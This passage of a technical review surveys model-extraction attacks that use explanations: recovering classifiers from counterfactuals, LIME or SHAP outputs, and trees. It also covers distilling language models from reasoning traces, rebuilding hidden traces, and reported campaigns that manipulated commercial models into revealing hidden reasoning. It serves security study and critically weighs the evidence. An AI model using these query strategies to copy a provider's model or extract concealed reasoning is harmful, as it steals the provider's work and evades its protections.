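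Finding this line took about 20 queries with labels alone. Like the labels, the counterfactual does not reveal the confidence scale. But if the service also returns the first applicant's confidence, 0.269, the attacker can convert it to log-odds of −1 and recover the complete model from one request.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one counterfactual reveals the boundary of any linear classifier, however many inputs it has, if the service uses a smooth distance measure such as straight-line distance. For other measures, the paper gives a method that normally needs $p+1$ counterfactuals for a model with $p$ inputs.

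One such measure adds up the sizes of the changes. By this measure, the nearest approved applicant to (0, 0) is (0.5, 0), because raising income is the cheapest way to gain approval. This shows that income has the larger weight, but not by how much. A second query at (0, 1) returns (1, 1), and the line through the two answers is the boundary. (Two queries are enough here. The general method uses an extra one to choose starting points whose answers cannot repeat each other.)

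Wachter and colleagues suggested a weighted version of this measure as a sensible first choice. Using it for a model with 20 inputs would raise the number of counterfactuals needed from one to 21. An attacker who received exact confidences would also need 21 queries, so counterfactuals would have no advantage over confidences, though they would still require far fewer queries than labels.

A lender might prefer robust counterfactuals, which would still lead to approval if the applicant's figures changed slightly. Otto and colleagues find that extracting the model from these takes twice as many queries, assuming the attacker knows the safety margin. However, the attacker uses the extra queries only to get the starting applicants' labels, which the lender's service returns anyway.

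Otto and colleagues also consider attackers who cannot choose their queries, such as a rival with leaked letters. Suppose the letters show that the lender refused (0, 0) and approved (1, 0). A straight path crosses a linear boundary only once, so the lender must also approve (2, 0). If the first letter gives (0.5, 0) as the nearest counterfactual by total change, the lender must refuse every applicant whose inputs differ from (0, 0) by less than 0.5 in total.

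### Counterfactuals as training data

For a neural network, one counterfactual describes only a small part of the boundary. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) therefore trained surrogates on both the records they submitted and the counterfactuals they got back. Each query supplied one record from each class, so the training data were balanced.

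One target was a neural network trained on Adult, a dataset of US census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The counterfactuals came from DiCE. The next table shows the surrogate's fidelity with one counterfactual per query.

| What the attacker knows about the target's data | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Has records from the same source | 89% | 94–95% |
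| The distribution of each input separately | 86% | 93–94% |
| Only the possible input values | 82% | 84–86% |

Knowing the network's design made little difference. Fidelity rose further when the service returned three, five or seven diverse counterfactuals per query. Diverse counterfactuals give a refused applicant a choice of what to change, but they also show an attacker more of the decision boundary.

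For comparison, a surrogate trained on 8,059 predictions without counterfactuals had a fidelity of 81 percent. This baseline was probably faulty, which would make the advantage of counterfactuals look larger than it was. Its accuracy on Adult was 76.1 percent, and about 76 percent of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less. On a dataset of credit card clients, its accuracy was 77.9 percent, and about 78 percent of the clients did not default. Surrogates that gave everyone the more common answer would have had about the same accuracy. The attacker who knew only the possible input values may therefore have done just a few points better than a surrogate that had learned nothing.

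### A surrogate boundary in the wrong place

Treating counterfactuals as ordinary training records can push the surrogate's boundary to one side. Suppose the lender's income cutoff for applicants with no debt is 0.5, and only income can change. The attacker submits an income of 0.1, and the service returns a counterfactual of 0.51. A surrogate trained on these two records tends to put its boundary about midway, at 0.3. It would then approve an applicant with an income of 0.4, whom the lender would refuse.

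*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) solves this by submitting the counterfactual as a new query. The service returns an income of 0.49, the nearest income it would refuse. The true cutoff is the midpoint between 0.49 and 0.51. DualCF trains the surrogate on such pairs, and a variant called DualCFX also includes the original record. One pair is enough to recover a linear model exactly, even if each counterfactual lies slightly beyond the boundary, as long as both are the same distance from it.

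In tests on two artificial and three real datasets, Wang and colleagues found that DualCF and DualCFX had the highest fidelity when queries were few, but their advantage shrank as the number of queries grew. The comparison favors them somewhat, because they use two counterfactuals for each starting record instead of one.

DualCF also needs the service to explain approvals, which a lender has little reason to do. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, avoid this requirement by changing how the surrogate learns. Their method, counterfactual clamping, uses the fact that a counterfactual should have an approval probability of about 50 percent or slightly more. If the surrogate gives it a probability $p$ below 50 percent, the penalty is

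$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\bigl(4p(1-p)\bigr)$$

and at 50 percent or above there is no penalty. An ordinary approved record has a penalty of $-\ln p$, which is 0.69 at 50 percent and still 0.11 at 90 percent. Ordinary training therefore keeps raising the counterfactual's probability and pushes the boundary toward the refused applicants. Clamping removes that pressure.

With 400 queries and counterfactuals for refusals only, clamping reached 94 percent fidelity on test records for Adult and 99 percent for the credit card data, while the method of Aïvodji and colleagues reached 91 and 89 percent. Dissanayake and Dutta also compared clamping with DualCFX, and the next table shows fidelity with 200 starting records. HELOC is a dataset of people who applied for credit secured on their homes.

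| Dataset and surrogate | Ordinary training, both sides | DualCFX, both sides | Clamping, refusals only | Clamping, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, same design as target | 96% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Credit cards, different design | 96% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| HELOC, same design as target | 96% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| HELOC, different design | 95% | 92% | 91% | 97% |

Clamping did at least as well as DualCFX when both had the same data. The attacker did 6 percentage points worse on HELOC, and 1 to 3 points worse on the credit card data, when only refusals were explained. Part of that gap may come from having fewer training records, since the attacker who received counterfactuals for both sides also received more of them.

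### How the number of queries grows

On a curved boundary, the line from an applicant to the nearest counterfactual still meets the boundary at a right angle, so the attacker learns the boundary's direction at one point from each answer. The attacker can draw a flat surface tangent to the boundary at each of these points and combine the surfaces into an approximation of the boundary.

Dissanayake and Dutta analyze this method for a smooth boundary around a convex approved region, one with no dents. With $n$ random queries and $d$ inputs to the model, the expected share of applicants on whom the two models disagree shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-2/(d-1)}$ when $n$ is large. At that rate, halving the error takes twice as many queries with three inputs and 32 times as many with 11, though the error fell faster in their experiments.

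For a linear model that explains only refusals, the probability of recovering the boundary from $n$ random queries is

$$1-(1-v)^n$$

where $v$ is the share of possible applicants whom the model refuses. If it refuses 75 percent of them, the attacker succeeds with probability 75 percent after one query and 98 percent after three. An attacker who invents an applicant with no income and heavy debt would almost certainly need only one.

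The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, and the attacker needs a counterfactual on each. Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each one. With $n$ random queries, the probability of success is at least $1-k(1-v^*)^n$, where $k$ is the number of cells that the boundary crosses and $v^*$ is the chance that a query's counterfactual lands in the least likely of those cells. If $k$ is 7 and $v^*$ is 5 percent, 100 queries would succeed at least about 96 percent of the time. But $k$ and $v^*$ depend on the hidden boundary, so an attacker cannot use the formula to plan an attack.

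### Recovering trees and forests

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents the Tree Reconstruction Attack, which recovers decision trees and random forests exactly. The attacker submits the applicant at the center of a region and requests the nearest counterfactual within that region. The counterfactual shows where the decision changes, so the attacker splits the region there and repeats the process on each part. If the region contains no counterfactual, every applicant in it gets the same decision.

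Suppose the lender uses the small tree described earlier, which approves applicants with an income above 40 and a debt of 30 or less. Both inputs run from 0 to 100.

| Region | Center (income, debt) | Decision | Nearest counterfactual | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | (50, 50) | Refused | (50, 30) | Split at a debt of 30 |
| Debt of 30 or less | (50, 15) | Approved | (40, 15) | Split at an income of 40 |
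| Debt above 30 | (50, 65) | Refused | None | All refused |
| Debt of 30 or less, income of 40 or less | (20, 15) | Refused | None | All refused |
| Debt of 30 or less, income above 40 | (70, 15) | Approved | None | All approved |

Five requests recover the complete decision rule. The copied tree tests debt before income, unlike the original, but makes the same decision for every applicant.

Khouna and colleagues tested the attack on random forests trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. Exact recovery took an average of 74 queries for forests of five trees, 148 for forests of 50 and 130 for forests of 100. The largest forests had nearly 7,000 branching points and endpoints on average. The query counts are low largely because the dataset has only five inputs, three of them yes-or-no. Many of the trees' branches are redundant, so a much smaller tree can make the same decisions.

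The attack also recovered single decision trees, usually with orders of magnitude fewer queries than the path-finding attack of Tramèr and colleagues. Its advantage was smaller for large trees trained on datasets with more than 40 inputs.

In the worst case, the thresholds divide the input space into a grid and the attack has to examine every cell. If input $i$ has $s_i$ thresholds, the bound given by Khouna and colleagues simplifies to

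$$2\prod_i (s_i+1)-1$$

A tree with two inputs and ten thresholds on each would take up to 241 queries to copy, and one with five such inputs up to 322,101. Real trees can take far fewer, and an attacker who needs only about 100 queries could pass for an ordinary dealer. Oksuz and colleagues note that defenses that rely only on detecting large numbers of queries become less convincing as attacks need fewer of them.

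### What the service has to return

These attacks differ widely in what they require from the service.

| Attack | Answers the attacker needs | Obstacle at an ordinary lender |
|---|---|---|
| Aïvodji and colleagues | Counterfactuals for refused and approved applicants, not necessarily the nearest | Approved applicants rarely need an explanation |
| DualCF | A counterfactual for each counterfactual | The same |
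| Clamping | Counterfactuals for refusals, fairly close to the boundary | None |
| Tree Reconstruction Attack | The exact nearest counterfactual in any region the attacker chooses, or confirmation that none exists | The service would need an exact search and a way to set the region |
| Otto and colleagues | The exact nearest counterfactual, with no limits on input values | Approximate searches and limits on valid inputs |

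None of the published experiments described here attacked a commercial service, so the last column is a judgment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that explaining favorable decisions is uncommon, and Dissanayake and Dutta say that practical software usually returns a close counterfactual, but not always the nearest one. Clamping is therefore the most realistic of these attacks for the lender to test.

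The Tree Reconstruction Attack would be more realistic if the lender let applicants limit which inputs could change and by how much. The lender would also need to use exact search software to find the counterfactuals. Khouna and colleagues used a program that solves an optimization problem for each counterfactual, which could take much more computation than a prediction.

### Counterfactuals that are less useful to an attacker

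Exact recovery can fail if the returned counterfactual is not the nearest one. Suppose the service answers the query at (0, 0) with (0.7, 0.1), which would be approved but lies beyond the boundary. An attacker who assumed this was the nearest counterfactual would calculate a boundary of $7a + b = 5$ and wrongly conclude that more debt helps an applicant.

Limits on valid inputs can have a similar effect. If debt cannot go below zero, the nearest valid counterfactual to (0, 0) is (0.5, 0), which suggests that debt does not matter. The attacker can avoid this mistake by starting farther from the limit. A query at (0, 0.5) returns (0.6, 0.2), which gives the correct ratio of the weights.

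The attacker may also assume the wrong measure of distance. The software package described in *counterfactuals* (2023) lets users replace the default measure, for example with the number of inputs that change. An attacker who wrongly assumed straight-line distance would misread the direction of the change. However, an attacker who collects enough boundary points can solve for a linear model's weights without knowing the measure.

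Inexact counterfactuals do much less harm to surrogate training. Khouna and colleagues found that DiCE's approximate counterfactuals usually produced better surrogates than exact ones, probably because they were more varied. Dissanayake and Dutta tested several kinds of counterfactual on HELOC, using 200 queries and a surrogate with a different design from the target's.

| Counterfactuals for refusals | Ordinary training | Clamping |
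|---|---|---|
| Nearest by straight-line distance | 93% | 96% |
| Nearest by total change | 94% | 96% |
| DiCE, with four inputs fixed | 95% | 95% |
| Nearest real approved record | 94% | 96% |
| Robust (ROAR) | 93% | 95% |
| Realistic, generated by a neural network (C-CHVAE) | 78% | 82% |

Only C-CHVAE weakened the attack substantially. Neither realism nor distance from the boundary fully explains this, because real records also tended to lie well inside the approved region, yet they helped the attack as much as the nearest counterfactuals did. Using real records also exposes actual customers. The lender would need to test its own explanation method, because a general description such as "realistic" does not predict the risk.

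Some methods can return different counterfactuals for the same applicant, even if the lender adds no noise. The method of Wachter and colleagues starts its search from several random points and keeps the best result. This variation can help the attacker. If the service returns (0.4, −0.2) for (0, 0) once and (0.5, 0) another time, both points lie on the boundary, and the attacker can recover the lender's rule from the line through them.

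If the counterfactuals lie beyond the boundary by varying amounts, the attacker can still use the midpoint search described earlier. But that search can start from any approved applicant, so the counterfactuals would add little.

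## How much of the gain comes from the explanation

AUTOLYCUS uses LIME or SHAP explanations to choose its queries, and it needs far fewer queries than earlier attacks. Oksuz and colleagues compared it with a surrogate trained only on the attacker's starting records and with figures from other papers, but not with the same search run without explanations. The gain could therefore come from the search itself rather than the explanations.

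Magara and colleagues ran that comparison. The search uses the explanation's ranking to choose which inputs to change and LIME's bin edges to choose their new values. The researchers replaced one of these at a time and kept the rest of the attack the same.

### Replacing one component at a time

The experiments used six tabular datasets: crops, handwritten digits, breast cancer, census incomes, nursery school applications and mushrooms. The targets were logistic regressions, naive Bayes classifiers, nearest-neighbor classifiers, decision trees and random forests, giving 30 combinations of dataset and model. Magara and colleagues trained the target in each combination ten times, on different random splits of the data. They ran both versions of the attack on the same ten targets, with the same starting records and a limit of 1,000 queries (100 for breast cancer).

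A test of the ranking compared two versions of the attack, one that changed the three inputs with the largest attributions and one that changed three inputs at random. On average, the SHAP ranking did 0.16 percentage points worse than random choice, and the LIME ranking did 0.64 points worse. The 95 percent intervals run from −1.8 to +1.4 points for SHAP and from −2.5 to +1.2 for LIME, so any average benefit is probably small. Individual results varied more. Both rankings helped by 5 to 10 points against decision trees and random forests trained on the mushroom data, but the SHAP ranking lowered fidelity by 11 points against a logistic regression trained on the same data. The ranking could not affect the attack on the lender's three-input model, because both versions changed all three inputs.

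The bin edges had a larger effect. Take the refused applicant with an income of 45, whose LIME explanation gives an income bin of 38 to 52. With the edges, the search tries incomes one unit outside the bin, 37 and 53. Without them, it tries incomes one unit from the applicant's own, 44 and 46. At 53 the score is 45.4 and the lender approves the loan, while the other three incomes lead to refusals. (The AUTOLYCUS paper recommends a step of 0.01 past the edge for continuous inputs, but Magara and colleagues used one unit in this test.)

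Across the 30 combinations, the edges raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average. The gain was statistically significant in 12 combinations after correction for the number of tests. On the crop data, the gain was between 15 and 41 points for every type of model.

The largest gains may be partly due to a weak comparison. A step of one unit barely changes an input such as humidity in percent, so the search without edges may have stayed close to its starting records. Repeating that search with longer steps, scaled to the spread of each input, would separate the gain from the edges from the gain from moving farther.

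### Edges from the attacker's own records

LIME's default edges are quartiles of the background data, so an attacker with similar records can calculate its own edges. Magara and colleagues tested this in the 12 combinations where the edges had clearly helped. The attacker's edges did as well as the service's. They were 0.7 points better on average, and the two never differed by more than 3.4 points. If the lender's rival calculated a median income of 53 instead of 52, its search would try an income of 54 and still find an approval.

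On the crop data, 17 records, one for each crop, were enough to produce edges as useful as the service's against logistic regressions and decision trees. The digits data needed more than ten records, since edges from ten added 12.9 points against a logistic regression, compared with 18.6 for the service's edges.

Magara and colleagues also tested LIME's option of choosing edges using labels. The attacker labeled its starting records with the target's predictions, and again neither set of edges was consistently better. Earlier, when Oksuz and colleagues added random noise to the edges on the crop data, AUTOLYCUS became slightly stronger, which also suggests that the exact values did not matter.

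The service's edges helped more when the attacker lacked records from many classes. When the attacker had records from only 6 of the 17 crops or 4 of the 10 digits, it did 5.4 points better with the service's edges than with its own, and it did better with them in all eight combinations tested. With 11 crops or 7 digits, the advantage was 1.2 points. Even with records from only 6 crops or 4 digits, the attacker did 20 points better with its own edges than with none.

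The missing classes hurt the attack mainly by limiting its starting records. The attacker lost 20.2 points when only those records were restricted, and 1.3 points when only the records used to calculate the edges were. An attacker who lacks some classes mainly needs examples of them, which LIME's edges do not provide.

### CUTPURSE, an attack without explanations

The attacker doesn't need explanations, because it can choose inputs at random and calculate its own edges. Magara and colleagues built such an attack, CUTPURSE, which has three stages.

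1. Create up to 15 varied records by combining or altering the starting records. Keep them fairly close to the starting records but far from each other, and query the target on each.
2. Take up to ten pairs of starting records with different predicted labels. For each pair, mix the two records' values to make a new record, then search between it and one of the originals by halving the distance eight times. This produces queries close to the decision boundary.
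3. Expand the collection as AUTOLYCUS does, but choose the inputs at random and use the attacker's own edges.

The attacker then trains a surrogate on the answers. The table compares average fidelity for CUTPURSE and four versions of the AUTOLYCUS search. The continuous group includes the census data, where only three of the 11 inputs are continuous.

| Attack | Continuous data | Categorical data |
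|---|---|---|
| Random inputs, no edges | 63.9% | 78.6% |
| LIME ranking, no edges | 63.3% | 82.4% |
| LIME ranking and edges (AUTOLYCUS) | 72.7% | 83.6% |
| Random inputs, attacker's edges | 73.7% | 82.8% |
| CUTPURSE | 79.6% | 81.1% |

On continuous data, CUTPURSE beat AUTOLYCUS by 6.9 points. Only about one point came from replacing LIME's ranking and edges, and the rest came from the first two stages of CUTPURSE. On categorical data, CUTPURSE did 2.5 points worse. The software codes categories as numbers in an arbitrary order, so an "edge" between two categories is not a useful target for the search. LIME's ranking improved results on categorical data by about 4 points when neither version had edges, but by almost nothing when both did.

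Step size also accounts for part of the 6.9-point lead, because CUTPURSE scaled its steps to each input and AUTOLYCUS used one-unit steps. When both used the same rule, the lead was 5.5 points with scaled steps and 4.0 with one-unit steps. With only 100 queries, CUTPURSE sometimes did worse than AUTOLYCUS, because the first two stages can use more than half of the queries.

Logistic regression is open to a stronger attack than either of these. The service in these experiments returned a probability for every class, and the crop data have seven inputs. If the probabilities were not rounded, an attacker could solve for the parameters of a standard logistic regression with eight queries, whereas CUTPURSE reached 91.6 percent fidelity after 1,000.

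Magara and colleagues attribute CUTPURSE's lead to a better attack and say it does not measure how much an explanation discloses. They limit their conclusions to default LIME and SHAP settings, tabular data, and an attacker who receives probabilities, holds similar records and knows the type of model. They did not test neural networks or other uses of attributions, such as deciding how far to change an input. Their breast cancer results are imprecise because each test used 85 records, so a single disagreement changes fidelity by 1.2 points.

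### Explanations that do reveal the model

LIME's edges help the search without revealing anything about the target, whereas exact gradients and nearest counterfactuals depend directly on it. To judge any part of an explanation, a tester can ask whether it would change if the lender replaced only its model, and what an attacker would need to reproduce it. For the lender's three-input weighted sum, the answers are:

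| Part of the explanation | Changes with the model? | Changes with the background records? | How to reproduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's default bin edges | No | Yes | Similar records and no queries |
| Exact gradient | Yes | No | 4 queries that return scores |
| Nearest counterfactual | Yes | No | About 30 queries that return labels |
| SHAP value | Yes | Yes | 4 queries that return scores, plus the background average |

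Gradients and counterfactuals give the attacker information that it would otherwise need more queries to get. The number of queries saved depends on the model and on what else the service returns. For example, the second stage of CUTPURSE uses up to 80 queries for ten boundary searches, while a service that returns counterfactuals would supply ten boundary points in ten requests.

SHAP values contain information about the model, even though the SHAP ranking did not help AUTOLYCUS. For example, two SHAP explanations can reveal a weight in a weighted sum. That calculation needs the values themselves, but AUTOLYCUS uses only their order, so its result is weak evidence about attacks that use the values.

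### Checking a published claim

A reader can apply the same reasoning to any report that explanations made an attack stronger. These checks cover the most common faults.

1. Look for the same attack without the explanation. The 2026 review by Oksuz and colleagues describes a membership inference attack that used explanations to decide which parts of an image to alter. A version that chose the parts without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so the explanations deserved only some of the credit.

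2. Check that both attackers have the same data. On the flower data, AUTOLYCUS did better with SHAP than with LIME, which Oksuz and colleagues attribute to the extra starting records that the attacker had for SHAP. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, found that access to data like the target's matters more than the method of choosing queries. They add that published attacks often change both at once. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, sorted 47 papers on copying image classifiers by what the attacker knows, and no more than 11 shared the same assumptions.

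3. Compare equal budgets, and count everything the attacker receives. With one counterfactual per request, 100 requests produce 200 labeled records. A comparison with 100 ordinary queries shows what the service gives away per request, while a comparison with 200 shows whether points near the boundary are more useful than other records. Oliynyk and colleagues also recommend counting any queries that the attacker uses to choose between finished surrogates.

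4. Prefer averages to the best run. According to Magara and colleagues, the original AUTOLYCUS evaluation trained several surrogates on the same answers and reported the one closest to the target on the test data, although the AUTOLYCUS paper describes its results as averages. Choosing the best run can matter a great deal. If fidelity varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 runs will be about 3.7 points above the average.

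5. Look for several targets, each trained separately. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, copied three image classifiers with accuracies of 91.8, 93.6 and 97.1 percent, and reached fidelities of 90.6, 93.5 and 96.8 percent. The surrogates learned the targets' correct answers much better than their mistakes, so a more accurate target was easier to copy. The benefit of a query strategy also varied. With 1,000 queries, one strategy raised fidelity by 1.9 points against one target and lowered it by 1.8 against another.

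6. Ask whether the attack without explanations was a good one. With 5,000 queries that returned only labels, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber reached 89.2 percent fidelity on CIFAR-10. They list an earlier attack that used labels and explanations and reached 72.5 percent with 8,000 queries. The two are not a matched pair, because the targets differed and the label-only surrogate started from a network already trained on other images. But the gap is large enough to show that a poorly tuned baseline could make an explanation look far more valuable than it is.

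7. Find out whether the attacker could produce the explanation itself. Allana and colleagues describe an extraction attack that was just as accurate against models that returned no explanations. A matched test should therefore include an attacker who calculates a substitute from predictions or from its own records, with any extra queries counted in the budget.

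## Reasoning traces of language models as explanations

When a language model explains its answers with reasoning traces, an attacker who copies it through distillation can train on the steps as well as the answers.

### What the steps add

Suppose the lender uses a language model to assess applications, and the model refuses the applicant from the earlier example. The word "refused" gives a rival one label. A reasoning trace might add that the applicant starts with 20 points, gains 36 for income, loses 21 for debt and gains 4 for two years in the job, which makes 39, and that approval takes 45. The rival now has a worked example of how to score an applicant. (A trace need not reflect how the model actually reached its answer, but another model can still learn from steps that lead to correct answers.)

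In distillation, researchers usually call the surrogate model the student. For a question $x$, a trace $t$ and an answer $y$, training adjusts the student to minimize

$$-\log p(t \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, t)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the student gives to the text. With answers alone, only $-\log p(y \mid x)$ remains, so the student gets no practice at writing the steps. The lost material can be long. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, report an average of about 6,100 tokens per trace for R1, an openly available reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

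Traces from a stronger model can also teach a student model ways of reasoning that it lacks. According to *NaturalThoughts* (2025), reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, does not teach these ways of reasoning on its own but can build on them once the student has learned them.

### Students trained with and without traces

R1 shows its reasoning traces, so Zhang and colleagues could train student models on its answers with and without the traces. They used 10,000 questions and two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each student solved in competition mathematics (MATH500), science and mathematics exams (JEEBench) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

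| Training data from R1 | Math, Qwen | Math, Llama | Exams, Qwen | Exams, Llama | Code, Qwen | Code, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 | 28.9 | 13.1 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 25.6 | 11.7 |
| Answers and full traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 | 33.2 | 9.8 |

Training on full traces gave higher scores than training on answers alone in every column, by 22.1 percentage points for Qwen on the exams but by only 0.2 for Llama on code. Adding summaries to the answers raised scores by at most 2.4 points. Replacing traces with summaries therefore removes most of the benefit for an attacker who trains directly on the service's output.

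Comparing students trained on full traces with students trained on answers alone can exaggerate what the traces taught, because training on answers alone made four of the six results worse than no extra training. On mathematics, Qwen trained on full traces scored 11.2 points higher than Qwen trained on answers alone, but only 1.0 point higher than the original model. These figures also measure accuracy rather than fidelity, so they do not show how closely a student imitates R1.

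A trace helps only if the student model can learn from it. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) compared students trained on answers alone with students trained on answers and traces that the student model had written. Each kind of training did better on one of two question-answering benchmarks. Training on traces refined to suit the student did better than either on both benchmarks, for four students from two model families. So a detailed trace can be less useful to an attacker than a simpler one.

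### Rebuilding a hidden trace

An attacker who cannot see a model's reasoning traces can generate substitutes. Zhang and colleagues did this with a method they call trace inversion. They trained a model to reproduce the visible traces of a helper model from the corresponding questions, answers and summaries. They then gave the trained model the target's answers and summaries, and trained a student model on the traces it generated.

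When R1 was the target and the helper was a much weaker model, the rebuilt traces brought Qwen to 71.8 percent on mathematics and 36.3 percent on the exams. On the exams, the rebuilt traces produced about two-thirds of the gain that real traces produced over answers alone. The test favored the attack somewhat, because DeepSeek had made the helper by training a small model on R1's outputs.

Withholding the summaries as well made the attack much weaker. With the same weak helper, the students beat their untrained versions in only two of the six columns, by at most 2.7 points. Zhang and colleagues call this version of the attack effective because it usually beat training on answers, but it left most of the students worse than before training.

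They also attacked GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model that returns summaries but not traces. Collecting 10,000 answers and summaries cost $173. The next table includes students trained on the helper's own traces, which an attacker could get without querying GPT-5.4 mini.

| Training data | Math, Qwen | Math, Llama | Exams, Qwen | Exams, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
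| Target's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Rebuilt traces, weak helper | 73.2 | 48.3 | 31.6 | 16.8 |
| Weak helper's own traces | 63.2 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 11.3 |
| Rebuilt traces, R1 as helper | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 19.9 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |

The attack by Zhang and colleagues raised Llama's mathematics score from 42.1 percent before any training to 52.4 percent, a gain of about 10 points. They emphasize the 36-point gap between 52.4 percent and the 16.4 percent Llama scored after training on answers and summaries. But the students trained on summaries did so badly that they had probably learned a poor answer format, which makes them a weak baseline.

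In the last two rows, R1's own traces did at least as well as the rebuilt ones in three of the four columns, so GPT-5.4 mini's answers added little for an attacker who already had R1. R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests. With the weak helper, the rebuilt traces were ahead by 5.5 to 11.9 points in three columns and behind by 0.5 in the other. An attacker therefore gains most when the target is much better than any model whose traces are freely available.

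*TraceForge* (2026) tests the value of traces more cleanly by pairing the same answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 model with traces from different sources, so any difference between the student models comes from the traces.

### Whether exact traces still matter after more training

OpenAI ran its own comparison in November 2026. According to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, OpenAI trained the same base model on either exact traces or the summaries and final answers that users normally see. The models trained on exact traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) adds that they had this advantage after fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning.

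Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), by contrast, argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a realistic attacker would continue with reinforcement learning after distillation, while most tests of defenses stop before it. In their experiments, data that current services readily return improved reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. They infer that a defense probably fails if it reveals enough to reconstruct approximate traces.

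Both results could be right. OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning and tested cybersecurity, where a student may have more trouble finding the missing steps by itself. If traces mainly provide a good starting point for reinforcement learning, an approximate trace may be enough for an attacker who can afford a long training run. Hiding traces would then raise the attacker's costs without limiting what the student eventually learns. To settle the question, someone would need to train some students on exact traces, others on summaries and others on answers, then compare them after different amounts of reinforcement learning.

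### The campaigns that companies have reported

In February 2026, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on its models, as The Deep View reported in *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying abilities from its Claude models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary business customer could easily exceed. Anthropic says it recognized the campaigns by repetitive prompts and coordination between accounts.

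Only part of this traffic was meant to collect reasoning traces. MiniMax mostly targeted coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek's requests included some designed to elicit step-by-step reasoning and others that had Claude grade answers.

Anthropic's September update, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It gives totals for five of them, over periods of different lengths. The daily averages below are each total divided by the number of days in its period.

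| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign targeted reasoning traces, and Anthropic says Alibaba used them to train its Qwen models. But not every exchange yielded a stolen trace, since most of Zhipu's served to clean data it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed their own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers for training. The customers probably did not know, and some of their requests contained confidential information.

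SenseTime, another of the seven, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. This is secondary disclosure, one of the acquisition paths described earlier, and limiting SenseTime's own queries would not have prevented it. Anthropic says the seventh company, MiniMax, set up a service that resold access to American models, apparently to collect the conversations.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory in September. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and say the companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. StepFun does not appear in Anthropic's account, and Xiaomi and SenseTime are not among the six.

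On September 30, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about an operation to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It says the operators manipulated the models into revealing this reasoning, without breaking its encryption or gaining direct access to stored conversations. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI stopped the operation. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but was unsure whether all the activity was related.

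### How strong the accusations are

The public evidence comes almost entirely from the accusers. Anthropic says it identified the companies in its February post through network addresses, account details, the timing of their product plans and, in some cases, information from other firms, but it does not publish the underlying records. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to share more "for security reasons." Johnson's outlet, CyberScoop, asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply. Anthropic's two accounts also include no response from the companies they accuse.

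The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used them after mid-2025 for later versions of V3, but not for R1. The mistake does not disprove the campaigns, but it is a reason to treat the advisory's claims about specific models with caution.

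The accusers also have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic's February post argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China. CNAS (2026), a Washington policy institute, argues that distillation lets Chinese developers secure the gains from each new generation of American models. Outsiders cannot check the counts, although the accusers' interest does not make them wrong.

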